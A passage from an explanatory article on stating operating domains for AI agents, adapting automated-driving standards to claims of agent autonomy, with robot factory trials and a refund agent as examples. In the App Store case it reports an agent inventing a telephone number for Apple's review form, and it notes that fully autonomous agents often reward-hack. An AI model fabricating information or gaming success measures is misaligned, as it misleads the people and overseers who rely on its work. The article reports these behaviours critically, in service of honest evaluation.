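# Operating domains for AI agents: stating and checking the conditions behind a claim of autonomy

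## What a demonstration of an AI agent shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model acts repeatedly through tools, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. The tools can be a web browser, a company's payment software or a pair of mechanical hands. Developers usually present a new agent through a demonstration, which can be a film, a live session or a reported trial in which the agent completes a task. A demonstration shows that the agent can do that task under the conditions at the time. It doesn't show whether the agent would succeed under other conditions, or how much of the success was due to the people who set up the task and stood by, and developers often publish little about either.

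### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), DeepMind had already worked with Mercedes-Benz and the American robot maker Apptronik to try the model in Apollo 2 humanoid robots on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots did kitting, which means collecting the parts an assembly station needs and setting them out ready for use. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and the five-fingered hands. DeepMind reported a success rate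 of 96%.

A reader needs to know several things before concluding anything from that figure:

- Which parts the robot handled. Gasgoo mentions loose metal brackets and nothing else.
- How the workplace looked. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes bulk bins from which the robot took the brackets, and containers that it filled in the order the line required. It gives no account of the lighting, the position of the bins or any change to the station for the robot's sake.
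- How many attempts lie behind the percentage. DeepMind has not disclosed this, 凤凰网科技 reports, nor how long the task took or how fast the line ran.
- What counts as one success. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) ties the 96% to "pick-and-pack operations", and an operation could be a single bracket or a full container.
- Who reset the scene between attempts, and who helped during them. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, notes that Google has not revealed how often people had to assist the robots.
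- How well people do the same job. Google published no comparison, according to Monitor.

The number of attempts matters because a 96% success rate could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. With 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 80% to just under 100%. With 1,000, it runs from roughly 95% to 97%. The unit of counting matters just as much. Suppose a container takes ten brackets and errors are independent. If a success is one correctly placed bracket, the robot fills a container without a mistake about 66% of the time (0.96<sup>10</sup>). If a success is a whole container, the robot must be placing single brackets correctly about 99.6% of the time.

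DeepMind presents the trial as a proof of concept, and 96% is a strong result for one, because a humanoid robot did a real factory job on working lines. But the company has not stated enough for a plant manager to work out how many people a shift would still need.

### Model, harness, environment and people

A result like this one depends on several components, and it is easy to credit one for what another did. The *model* is the trained network that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. The *harness*, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages memory. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, the harness would include whatever code connected the model that tracked the workflow to the model that moved the hands. The *environment* is everything the agent reads or acts on, such as accounts, files, websites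 and test suites for a software agent, or bins, brackets and containers for the robot.

People contribute both before and during a run. *Preparation* is human work before a run that makes success more likely, such as writing instructions, building tests, cleaning data or training the model further for a job. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, cites Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of post-training (further training of an already trained model) raised performance markedly, and that performance then dropped only a little on the real Mercedes-Benz line. The model that scored 96% had therefore received weeks of post-training, and Cardenas's remark suggests that it would have scored a good deal lower without it.

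*Intervention* is human action during a run that changes what the agent does or removes an obstacle, such as freeing a jammed bracket or typing in a password that the agent could not find. The line between preparation and intervention depends on where a run begins and ends. A technician who tidies the bin between attempts at a container is preparing the next run if each attempt is its own run, but is intervening, perhaps dozens of times, if the run is an eight-hour shift. A developer can therefore truthfully report no interventions by defining the run as short.

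*Capability* is how well an agent performs, meaning how often it gets the right result and how quickly. *Autonomy* is the extent to which it works without human involvement. The two words often appear together in announcements, but an agent can have a lot of one and much less of the other.

In one test, an AI agent's capability exceeded its autonomy. For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote the app, signed it, published a privacy policy and filled in Apple's forms, and the app became available to the public. Programming accounted for about $25 of the $1,000 total cost, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent was capable of the whole job and did nearly all of it alone, but it forgot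 where certain credentials were stored and a person had to step in. Without that help, it might have stalled.

The reverse also happened in the same run. Apple's review process asks for a telephone number, and the agent made one up. Nobody had steered it to do so, so the step was autonomous even though the answer was false. Kapoor and colleagues report a broader pattern from their survey of similar projects. Fully autonomous agents often engage in reward hacking, which means they satisfy the measure of success without doing the work it stands for, so they finish without help but their owners cannot use the results.

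### Four ways to overstate autonomy

The most familiar omission is the tasks or takes that were not selected. DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Success rates can differ as much between tasks that look alike. For the preceding model, Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives company figures of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in, with the same robot and hands. Most people who watched a film of the unscrewing would assume that the robot could also screw the bulb back in.

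Choosing among takes has a similar effect. A robot that succeeds in 52% of attempts will produce at least one clean take in five tries about 97% of the time, and that take will look the same on film as one from a robot that never fails. But someone has to check the work of a robot that fails nearly half the time and redo what it got wrong, so a task with a low success rate requires human labour even when no one helps during the attempt.

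An agent can succeed in a prepared environment and fail in an ordinary one. Running Gemini Robotics 2 with another make of hand, the Apollo robot picked things up from a shelf with 76.3% accuracy, from a table with 68.4% and from the floor with 45.7%, according to humanoid.guide. The tests may have differed in other respects, but a gap of 30 points is large, and an organiser would gain most of it by putting everything on shelves, without changing the robot. Test sites for software agents can likewise be easier than the open web if they leave out common obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs (the puzzles by which websites screen out automated visitors), limits on the rate of requests, and fragile on-screen controls, any of which can stop an agent that could otherwise do the task.

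Undisclosed human help is harder for an audience to notice, since the helper may be off camera or in another building. In the projects that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded, and often only the people who had conducted the run gave an account of it. They warn that without careful records of who did what, "headline results can overstate agent autonomy". The same doubt applies to the Mercedes-Benz trial. 凤凰网科技 writes that the robot completed the sorting autonomously, which may be exactly right, but a reporter could naturally write the same of a robot that worked alone except when a technician untangled the brackets twice an hour. Readers would need a count of interventions to know which description fits.

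A demonstration also leaves out where the system stops working. The 4% of operations that failed at Mercedes-Benz could have ended with a bracket on the floor, the wrong bracket in the container or a robot that halted and waited. A dropped bracket delays work by a few seconds, but a wrong one may travel down the line until a worker tries to fit it. 智东西 quotes a commenter who said that on an assembly line the remaining 4% is what counts. The trial also left other conditions untested, such as other parts or a bin that a worker has knocked askew. Success in one kind of work can be a poor guide to another. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents stayed coherent over long coding tasks when the harness supported them well, but were brittle when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. There, the tasks they could sustain were ten to a hundred times shorter.

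None of the four requires deceit. DeepMind published the weak results along with the strong ones, but Gasgoo, 凤凰网科技 and 智东西 mentioned only the 96% in their headlines, not the dustpan. Tidying a workspace before visitors arrive is ordinary courtesy. Human help can be good practice in a test meant to find the most an agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues recommend allowing it when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, provided evaluators document it. A developer who has tried a system in two factories may not mention its limits because they don't know how it would do in a third. The audience still overestimates the agent's independence, whatever the developer intended.

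### A refund agent before an audience

The same difficulties arise in office work, where failures are harder to see. Suppose a software company has built an agent to handle refund requests for online shops and demonstrates it to shop owners. The agent receives 20 customer messages. For each one, it looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy, pays or declines the refund, and replies to the customer. All 20 decisions agree with the policy, and nobody in the room touches a keyboard. The presenter then tells the audience that the agent handled 20 of 20 requests and works autonomously.

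People disagree about what else the company owes that audience, and there are four main views. The first is that a developer should declare the agent's operating domain in advance, meaning the tasks, inputs, tools, environment, permissions and human support under which the claim holds. The precedent is automated driving, where manufacturers specify the operating conditions for which they designed a system. The second is that autonomy should be judged by the work that people still do. The third comes from evaluators who want early warning of what agents may soon be able to do. They favour testing under the best conditions they can arrange, since a poor set-up can hide an ability that the model has. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that no list of conditions is enough, because the condition that causes the failure may be one that nobody thought to write down. Much of the disagreement is about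 facts: how much preparation contributes to a result, how much human help lies behind results that developers report as autonomous, whether declaring limits has kept manufacturers honest about automated driving, and whether an outside evaluator can detect support that a developer has hidden.

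## How automated driving defines where a system may operate

Engineers of automated vehicles have had a common vocabulary for such conditions since 2014, when SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aircraft industries, issued the first edition of the standard J3016. The latest edition as of March 2026 is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International wrote with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. J3016 defines terms and places no duties on anyone. Other organisations have since worked out how to write the conditions down in detail and how a computer can check them.

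### The driving task, the fallback and the six levels

J3016 starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights, horn or gestures. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or departure time, so a car can perform all of it even if a person typed in the address.

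The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. It can cover the kind of road, the area, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle for use only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

*Fallback* is the response when something the system needs for driving breaks, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. Either a person takes over the driving or stops the car safely, or the system stops it safely by itself. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system may handle a motorway traffic jam without help and still need a person to steer around a crash scene.

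The levels follow from who does each of these things, and from whether the ODD has limits:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
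| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 2 the driver has to supervise the whole time, because the system cannot recognise some events. At level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the system requests it, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If the person in the driver's seat is asleep when the motorway ends, the car finds a safe way to stop. A system that can pull over by itself in most circumstances, but not all, is still level 3, because someone has to be available for the rest. SAE International rules out levels such as 2.5 for the same reason, since either a person has a given job or no one does. Remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a vehicle that is stuck, does not change the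 level.

### What a level does and does not tell a buyer

The level doesn't specify where a system can operate, so it means little without the ODD. Driverless airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers that keep everyone else out. A level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower number. SAE International therefore treats the levels as names for different divisions of labour, not as a ranking, and says an accurate description of any system from level 1 to level 4 must state both the level and the ODD. It calls this pair a *usage specification*.

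Level 5 is the exception because it has no ODD limits. A level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere on its region's roads that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. It may stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, which would stop a person too. Its maker may also restrict it to the United States for legal or business reasons, but not technical ones. A robotaxi designed for one city centre is level 4, however well it drives there, and SAE International considers it wrong to call such a vehicle fully automated.

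A level also reflects what the manufacturer intends the system to do. The manufacturer assigns it from its own knowledge of the design, and in SAE International's view no set of tests could conclusively establish it from outside. A level 5 system that meets one road it cannot handle remains level 5. A level 3 user who has wrongly fallen asleep still counts as the person on standby. A prototype meant for level 4 is level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel and intervenes whenever necessary. This vocabulary suits engineers, who need to say what they are building before it works. It can mislead someone watching a demonstration, because "level 4" may be a correct description of a car even when its test driver has just had to intervene three times.

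SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions, such as collecting data. A vehicle that depends on them should be called cooperative.

### The attributes that make up an ODD

J3016 gives examples of ODDs but no full list of what an ODD should include. Developers use ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) for that. It grew out of *PAS 1883* (2020), a specification from BSI, Britain's national standards body. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025, and the 2025 edition, *PAS 1883* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard, with more examples. BSI also added attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

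ISO sorts the attributes into three classes. The limits in the right-hand column are illustrations of what a manufacturer might declare.

| Class | Attributes | Possible limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road type, lanes, signs, road edge and surface, junctions, temporary structures | Motorways only; no roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, lighting, connectivity | Rain below 2.5 mm per hour; daylight |
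| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the vehicle itself | No pedestrians; speed up to 70 km/h |

Scenery means whatever stays in one place, even if its state changes, so a drawbridge counts as scenery whether it is up or down. Connectivity counts as an environmental condition, so a car whose ODD requires a data connection can leave that ODD when the signal drops, even on a dry, empty road.

The attributes form a hierarchy, and a developer who names a broad one also claims everything beneath it. A draft of the standard (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour. Its developer may not list "rain" as within the ODD, since that would include downpours, and must specify the finer category instead. The rule puts the burden of being specific on the developer, because a vaguer declaration commits them to more.

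The table does not include people. The draft expressly leaves the role of the driver or dispatcher out of the ODD because the level already records it. An operating domain for an AI agent includes the human support behind a claim, so it corresponds more closely to SAE International's usage specification than to its ODD. A domain modeled only on the ODD would list the agent's inputs and tools but omit the technician.

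### An ODD as a condition that a computer can check

A computer can't test a condition as vague as "good weather". The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), a trade association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, has developed OpenODD, a format for writing an operational design domain (ODD) as conditions that can be tested. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 in April 2025, and developers can use it to write an ODD as a spreadsheet, among other forms. In the concept paper that preceded the standard, ASAM required that an ODD be readable by machines as well as people, and that its attributes be measurable and verifiable. For instance, "heavy rain" might be defined as a rate above 5 mm per hour with drops more than 1 mm across. Every situation must also be classifiable as either inside or outside the ODD.

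An ODD in this form is a logical condition over attributes. ASAM compares it to a database query that selects, from all the situations that could arise, those that meet the condition and so make up the ODD. In symbols, if *S* is the set of all describable situations, the ODD is a function from *S* to {true, false}.

In UN Regulation No. 157, governments agreed common rules for approving systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. The manufacturer specifies the operating conditions within limits set by the regulation. The regulation first allowed these systems to operate only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In 2022, governments agreed to raise the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

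Suppose a manufacturer designs a system for motorways with a central barrier and visible lane markings, in no more than light rain. Suppose too that it sets a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in the wet, which are the figures ISO uses in its draft to show how one attribute can depend on another. Let *r* be the rainfall in millimetres per hour and *v* the speed in kilometres per hour. The vehicle is inside its ODD when:

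(road = motorway) AND (central barrier = yes) AND (lane markings = visible) AND (*r* < 2.5) AND [(*r* = 0 AND *v* ≤ 70) OR (*r* > 0 AND *v* ≤ 40)]

Here is the condition applied to two moments on the same journey:

| Part of the condition | First moment: *r* = 1, *v* = 38 | Second moment: *r* = 1, *v* = 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, barrier, markings | True | True |
| Rain below 2.5 mm per hour | True | True |
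| Speed allowed for this rainfall | True | False |
| Whole condition | **Inside** | **Outside** |

The road and the weather are the same in both cases. A speed of 55 km/h is within the limit for dry roads, and rain of 1 mm per hour is within the limit for rain, so someone who checked speed and rain separately would pass both, even though the combination is outside the operating domain. The system can return to the domain by slowing to 40 km/h. If the rain reached 4 mm per hour, no speed would bring it back inside.

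The condition leaves out fog, though, so it holds even in fog so thick that the driver can't see the bonnet. ASAM has the ODD's author choose between two modes for handling such omissions. In *permissive* mode, anything the author has not mentioned is inside the ODD, and in *restrictive* mode it is outside. A blank restrictive ODD therefore allows no driving, while a blank permissive one allows everything in the underlying list of attributes, including lanes 1.5 metres wide, which few ordinary cars would fit. Restrictive mode is the safer basis for a public claim, since whatever the author forgot is excluded from the claim. Neither mode can exclude a hazard missing from the list of attributes itself, and ASAM accepts that no such list will be exhaustive.

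### Conditions designed for, expected and present

Much confusion comes from using one term for several things. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts it down to ambiguous definitions and to the lack of a separate term for the operational domain, which means a set of operating conditions whether or not anyone has designed a system for them. ISO now distinguishes between:

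- the *operational design domain*, for which the developer designed the system;
- the *target operational domain*, which is the set of conditions to expect in the place where the system will work;
- the *current operational domain*, which is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment.

For the lane-keeping system, the target domain might be the motorways around Munich over a whole year. That would include snow, roadworks and stretches with worn markings, which are all outside the ODD. Where the target domain is wider than the ODD, ISO requires measures to deal with the difference. Comparing the two domains is useful to a buyer even before any testing. If rain around Munich exceeds the system's limit of 2.5 mm per hour for 200 hours a year, someone else has to drive during those hours.

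While the vehicle is moving, the system has to compare the current domain with the ODD. This means tracking the value of each attribute in near real time and predicting an exit from the ODD early enough to act on it. When an exit is imminent, the system can ask the person on standby to take over, switch to a reduced mode of operation, or begin to stop. In trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring, which is another job that an audience would not see. Some of the checking can happen before the car reaches the road. In a map format from the NDS Association, a server marks roads and lanes as allowed or prohibited for a given system, and the vehicle checks the marking before switching the system on. The server uses infrastructure data and reports from the fleet, with human supervision where needed, so an "allowed" marking may depend on the judgement of someone outside the car.

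According to SAE International, all level 3 and level 4 systems are designed to refuse to operate outside their ODDs. Level 1 and level 2 systems need not be designed this way. A driver may be able to switch on a level 2 motorway system on a country lane, and it is up to the driver to know that the maker did not intend it for use there.

It is not always clear when a vehicle has left its ODD. SAE International describes a level 3 system that requires visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It steers by its map and the car in front until the lines reappear. When the lines later fade for longer, the system prompts the person to take over. Read literally, the vehicle left its ODD both times, but SAE International lets the system determine when a passing change calls for fallback. This makes sense on the road, because a strict rule would make cars hand over control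 wherever the paint was worn. But it also lets the developer argue after a crash that the vehicle was, or was not, within its ODD. Under ISO's draft, the boundary could include a time limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that an outsider with the vehicle's log could check the developer's claim.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International defines the *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Up to level 3, the person is responsible for bringing the vehicle to this condition when necessary, although some level 3 systems can do so themselves in favourable circumstances. At levels 4 and 5, the system must always be able to do so. In one of SAE International's examples, a level 4 vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks at the side of the road and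 summons help.

What counts as a minimal risk condition depends on the situation. If the system is working and there is a clear hard shoulder, the vehicle can move out of traffic. If the system is impaired or there is no clear shoulder, the vehicle may stop in its lane, which SAE International also accepts as a minimal risk condition. Yet the same stop is called a *failure mitigation strategy* if the automated driving system has lost all power and another part of the vehicle applies the brakes. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a commentary criticising the term "minimal risk condition" as ambiguous. The criticism seems fair, because a manufacturer can promise that its cars will always reach a minimal risk condition without promising that they will move out of traffic.

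### From the ODD to test scenarios and a safety case

A *scenario* adds behaviour to the conditions described in an operational design domain (ODD). In ISO's method, engineers choose part of the ODD, such as a motorway in light rain, and specify how the vehicle should behave, what other road users do, and which events trigger those actions. For example, a car ahead might brake hard when the gap falls to 20 metres. Engineers then replace general terms with exact values that a simulator or test track can reproduce.

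The scenarios should fall on both sides of the ODD's boundary. For the lane-keeping system, a test inside the ODD could have another car cut in at 38 km/h in light rain. A test across the boundary could raise the rainfall from 2 to 3 mm per hour during the drive, to see whether the system detects the change and hands over to the driver in time. In a test outside the ODD, a driver could try to turn the system on while on a country road, and it should stay off. The tests outside the ODD matter for claims about independence because they show whether the vehicle itself enforces the limits stated in its manual.

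ISO also requires developers to compare their scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they have covered. Complete coverage is out of reach even for a modest system. Six attributes with four values each give 4,096 combinations, without counting what other cars might do. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to cover, and one guide is *exposure*, meaning how often the vehicle will meet each condition. Suppose a system makes one serious error per 100,000 km on dry roads and one per 10,000 km in light rain, both within its ODD. In a region where 5% of driving is in light rain and the rest is in the dry, it will make an error about every 69,000 km. Where the share is 30%, it will make one about every 27,000 km. The system and its ODD are the same in both regions, but an error rate measured in the first would badly mislead a buyer in the second.

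Developers bring all this together in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The ODD sets the scope of the argument, and the test results are the evidence. The developer also has to estimate and justify the remaining risk from scenarios that nobody has covered. ISO 34503 supplies only the language for describing the ODD. It doesn't include procedures for testing the attributes or requirements for monitoring them, so a manufacturer can describe an ODD perfectly without having shown that the vehicle performs well inside it.

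ODDs also change as developers extend a system to new roads or withdraw it from conditions that proved too difficult. One use ASAM foresees for a machine-readable ODD is comparing two versions to list the scenarios added and removed. If the lane-keeping system's maker raised its rain limit from 2.5 to 5 mm per hour, the comparison would list every scenario with rain between those limits, and the maker would not yet have test results for any of them.

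## The case for declaring the operating domain first

Supporters of this view hold that a claim about an agent is true or false only under stated conditions. "Our agent handles refunds" is too vague to test until the company says which refunds it handles, in which languages, and with whose help. They therefore argue that the developer should write down the conditions, test the agent under them, and publish them with the result.

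A developer who picks the conditions after seeing the results can present luck as skill. Suppose an agent gets 80% of refund requests right, whatever their type, and its developer tests it on ten requests in each of 12 categories. The chance of a perfect score in any one category is about 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>), so the chance of a perfect score in at least one of the 12 is about 74%. The developer could then name that category as the agent's domain and truthfully report ten out of ten, but the agent would get about 20 of the next 100 requests in that category wrong.

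### From driving to AI systems in general

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits, extended the ODD from driving to all kinds of AI. Khlaaf objects that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without fixing where it will operate. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess all the risks at once. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not a generic "vehicle", against particular airworthiness requirements. A company that deploys one model in several fields should likewise assess the risks of each use separately.

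Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories:

- the application, such as law or human health;
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data trained the model, with nine possible roles for a "human in the loop";
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race;
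- assets, such as data, money and computing power.

Assessors consider the categories in combination and write an entry for each hazard. One of Khlaaf's entries describes an image classifier that looks for skin cancer and whose training data represents some groups poorly. The trigger is its use on non-white skin. The application is human health, the vector is training data, the characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the frequency as probable. The assessors then propose remedies and rate the hazard again. One remedy would be to exclude the affected skin tones from the domain. This would make the developer's claim accurate but leave those patients without the service.

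The scheme would give a developer a good list of what could go wrong, but the developer would still have to write the limits of the operating domain. A car is either in rain below 2.5 mm per hour or it isn't, but an agent can't be inside or outside a category like "assets". Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard to later research, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

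### Three proposals from 2026

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies that the Forum produced with the consultancy Capgemini, addresses a gap between ability and permission. Companies could increasingly describe what an agent was able to do, but often had no consistent way to decide what it was allowed to do in a particular workflow. The guide's remedy is an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single document with seven parts:

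- identity and scope: the agent's job, what lies outside it, and a named owner;
- operating context: the workflow, users, systems, kinds of data, languages and jurisdictions;
- authority: what the agent may do freely, what needs a check first, and what it may never do;
- controls: the technical means of enforcing those limits;
- evidence: the tests the agent must pass before release, and again before anyone widens its authority;
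- monitoring: incidents, and every change since release;
- sign-offs: who approved the deployment, and when they must look at it again.

Each part has a completion test. The controls are complete only when a technical mechanism enforces every limit on authority. A payment system that rejects refunds over €150 would pass, but an instruction telling the model not to exceed that amount would be unlikely to. Each deployment needs its own profile, so a company that uses the same agent in two workflows writes two. When one agent calls another, the World Economic Forum says the second may do only what both have permission to do, so a marketing agent with no authority over money can't get a refund paid by asking the refund agent.

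Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define the ODD mathematically as a certified subset of all the states the world could be in while the agent is deployed. It has five dimensions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as time of day), the rules in force, and social norms such as privacy. The guarantees lapse outside this subset, even if the agent is physically capable of the task.

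Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before it sets out, a *user layer* checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the home's policies. An *operational layer* then compares the sensor data with the operational design domain (ODD). Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit, and the corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it lowers the maximum speed. A *functional layer* controls the robot's movement and halts it when a resident steps into the corridor. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an adequate design needs all three stages because the information arrives at different times. The closure of Room 15, for example, could not have been known when the plan was checked.

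Each layer makes a promise that holds with some probability, provided the layer before it has kept its own. If *p*<sub>U</sub>, *p*<sub>O</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> are the probabilities that the three layers succeed, the chance that the whole run is safe is at least

*p*<sub>U</sub> + *p*<sub>O</sub> + *p*<sub>F</sub> − 2

If the probability for each of the three layers is 99%, the formula gives at least 97% overall. The formula does not require the layers to fail independently, but it does require the three probabilities, and there is no established method for estimating them for agents. The steps of a run depend on one another, and several layers may use the same language model. Bensalem and colleagues accept that the formulas are for now a target for certification, and that the probabilities must be estimated again whenever the developer replaces the model.

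Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, doubts that anyone can fully specify an agent's work in advance. A request to prepare a business trip leaves out the budget, the hotel and the preferred train, so the agent has to infer these from company policy and past trips when it acts. Park therefore specifies the agent's job in advance, but not the details of each task. This *Agentic Job Description* has five parts: the mission, the workplace (the systems and people the agent deals with), the scope of its authority, the operational context (the manuals, records and tools it uses), and the method of evaluation.

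Park fills in the form for two agents. A travel assistant may make provisional bookings and draft payments within company limits, but must block a business-class ticket that the policy forbids. An equipment manager may stop a dangerous machine first and report afterwards, but may not restart it without a manager's approval. In both cases the proof of success comes from outside the agent, either an e-ticket arriving in the mailbox or a sensor reading zero revolutions. This requirement is useful because an agent can easily mistake a successful call to a booking system for a booked seat. But both agents are only designs. Park also concludes that repeated checking will inevitably make an agent reliable, which would follow only if the checks were correct.

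| Proposal | Use of the written record | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Finding hazards before deployment | Assessors carry out a new assessment |
| World Economic Forum | Authorising one deployment | Controls stop the agent or a named person decides |
| Bensalem and colleagues | Checking during a run whether the agent may act | Guarantees lapse; the system restricts the plan or a person takes over |
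| Park | Designing an agent for one job | Guardrails block the action |

A public claim of autonomy needs something from each of the 2026 proposals. Bensalem and colleagues provide a boundary that a computer can test, but their contracts concern safety, so a robot could satisfy them without ever bringing anyone water. Park provides evidence that the job was done. The World Economic Forum's profile covers the permissions and the people, but it is an internal company document that a customer watching a demonstration would not normally see.

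### Attributes for a software agent

The driving attributes carry over to an agent that works through software roughly as follows:

| Attribute | Nearest counterpart in driving | What the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | Road types and junctions | Tasks included and excluded; where a run begins and ends |
| Input formats and languages | Signs and lane markings | Channels, file types, length, languages |
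| Tools and versions | The vehicle itself | Model, harness and each tool, with version numbers |
| Permissions | None | What the agent may read, change, send and spend |
| Data state | Road surface | How complete and how recent the records must be |
| Other actors | Other road users | Customers, staff, other agents, people trying to deceive it |
| Time and cost limits | None | Maximum per run, and number of retries |
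| Human support | The level of automation | Preparation, help during a run, checking afterwards |
| Fallback | Fallback and minimal risk condition | Who takes over, how soon, and in what state they find the work |

The translation from cars to AI agents fails in several places, starting with measurement. A gauge can measure rain directly, but identifying the type of a task requires interpreting a message. A customer who writes "the blue one never came, so just send the green one or forget it" may want an exchange or a refund. Software would probably need a language model to decide which, perhaps the same model that runs the agent, so the boundary check can fail at the same time as the agent. Some customers will also deliberately word their messages to get past the check, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring rain.

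Permissions have no counterpart in the ODD. They let a software developer enforce some of the conditions an agent works under, whereas a carmaker can't control conditions such as rain. For example, a shop can set its payment system to reject every refund above a certain amount, whatever the agent tries to do.

An agent can also change its own conditions. Driving a car barely changes the road, but an agent that edits customer records alters the data for the next request, and one that can install software may gain tools that weren't listed when it started. The agent's supplier can also change the conditions overnight by replacing the underlying model. A domain stated without version numbers could therefore describe a system that is no longer in use.

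Stopping is also harder for an agent than for a car, which is in a stable condition once it has stopped on the hard shoulder. If an agent halts after paying a refund but before recording it, the refund still looks unpaid, and the next person to open the order may pay it again. The agent's fallback must therefore include finding out what it has already done.

### A written domain for the refund agent

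Here is a one-page operating domain for the refund agent from the demonstration to shop owners. The values are illustrative.

| Item | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide one customer's request for a refund on one order of physical goods; pay or decline it; reply |
| Run | From the arrival of the message to the reply or the handover to staff |
| Excluded | Exchanges, damaged goods, gift cards, subscriptions, bank disputes, legal threats |
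| Input | Email or web form; English or German; up to 500 words; no attachments |
| Software | Model, harness, order database, payment tool and email tool in the versions listed with this release |
| Permissions | Read orders; refund to the original payment method only; up to €150 per order once the parcel is back, or €40 before; up to €3,000 per day; no changes to orders or policy |
| Data | Order found; delivery record less than 24 hours old; shop confirmed its refund policy within the past 30 days |
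| Other actors | Sender is the account holder; no employee or other agent is working on the order |
| Limits per run | 10 minutes; €0.50 of computing; one payment attempt |
| Human support | Before: up to four hours of an employee's time to put the policy into a standard form. During: none inside the domain; one employee on duty for handovers. After: an employee checks a random 5% of decisions |
| Success | Decision and sum match the policy; the payment provider confirms any payment; the reply is accurate |
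| Claim to test | At least 95% success inside the domain |

Let *a* be the price of the goods in euros, *d* the refunds already paid that day, *h* the age of the delivery record in hours, *t* the minutes since the message arrived and *c* the computing cost so far in euros. The agent is inside its domain when:

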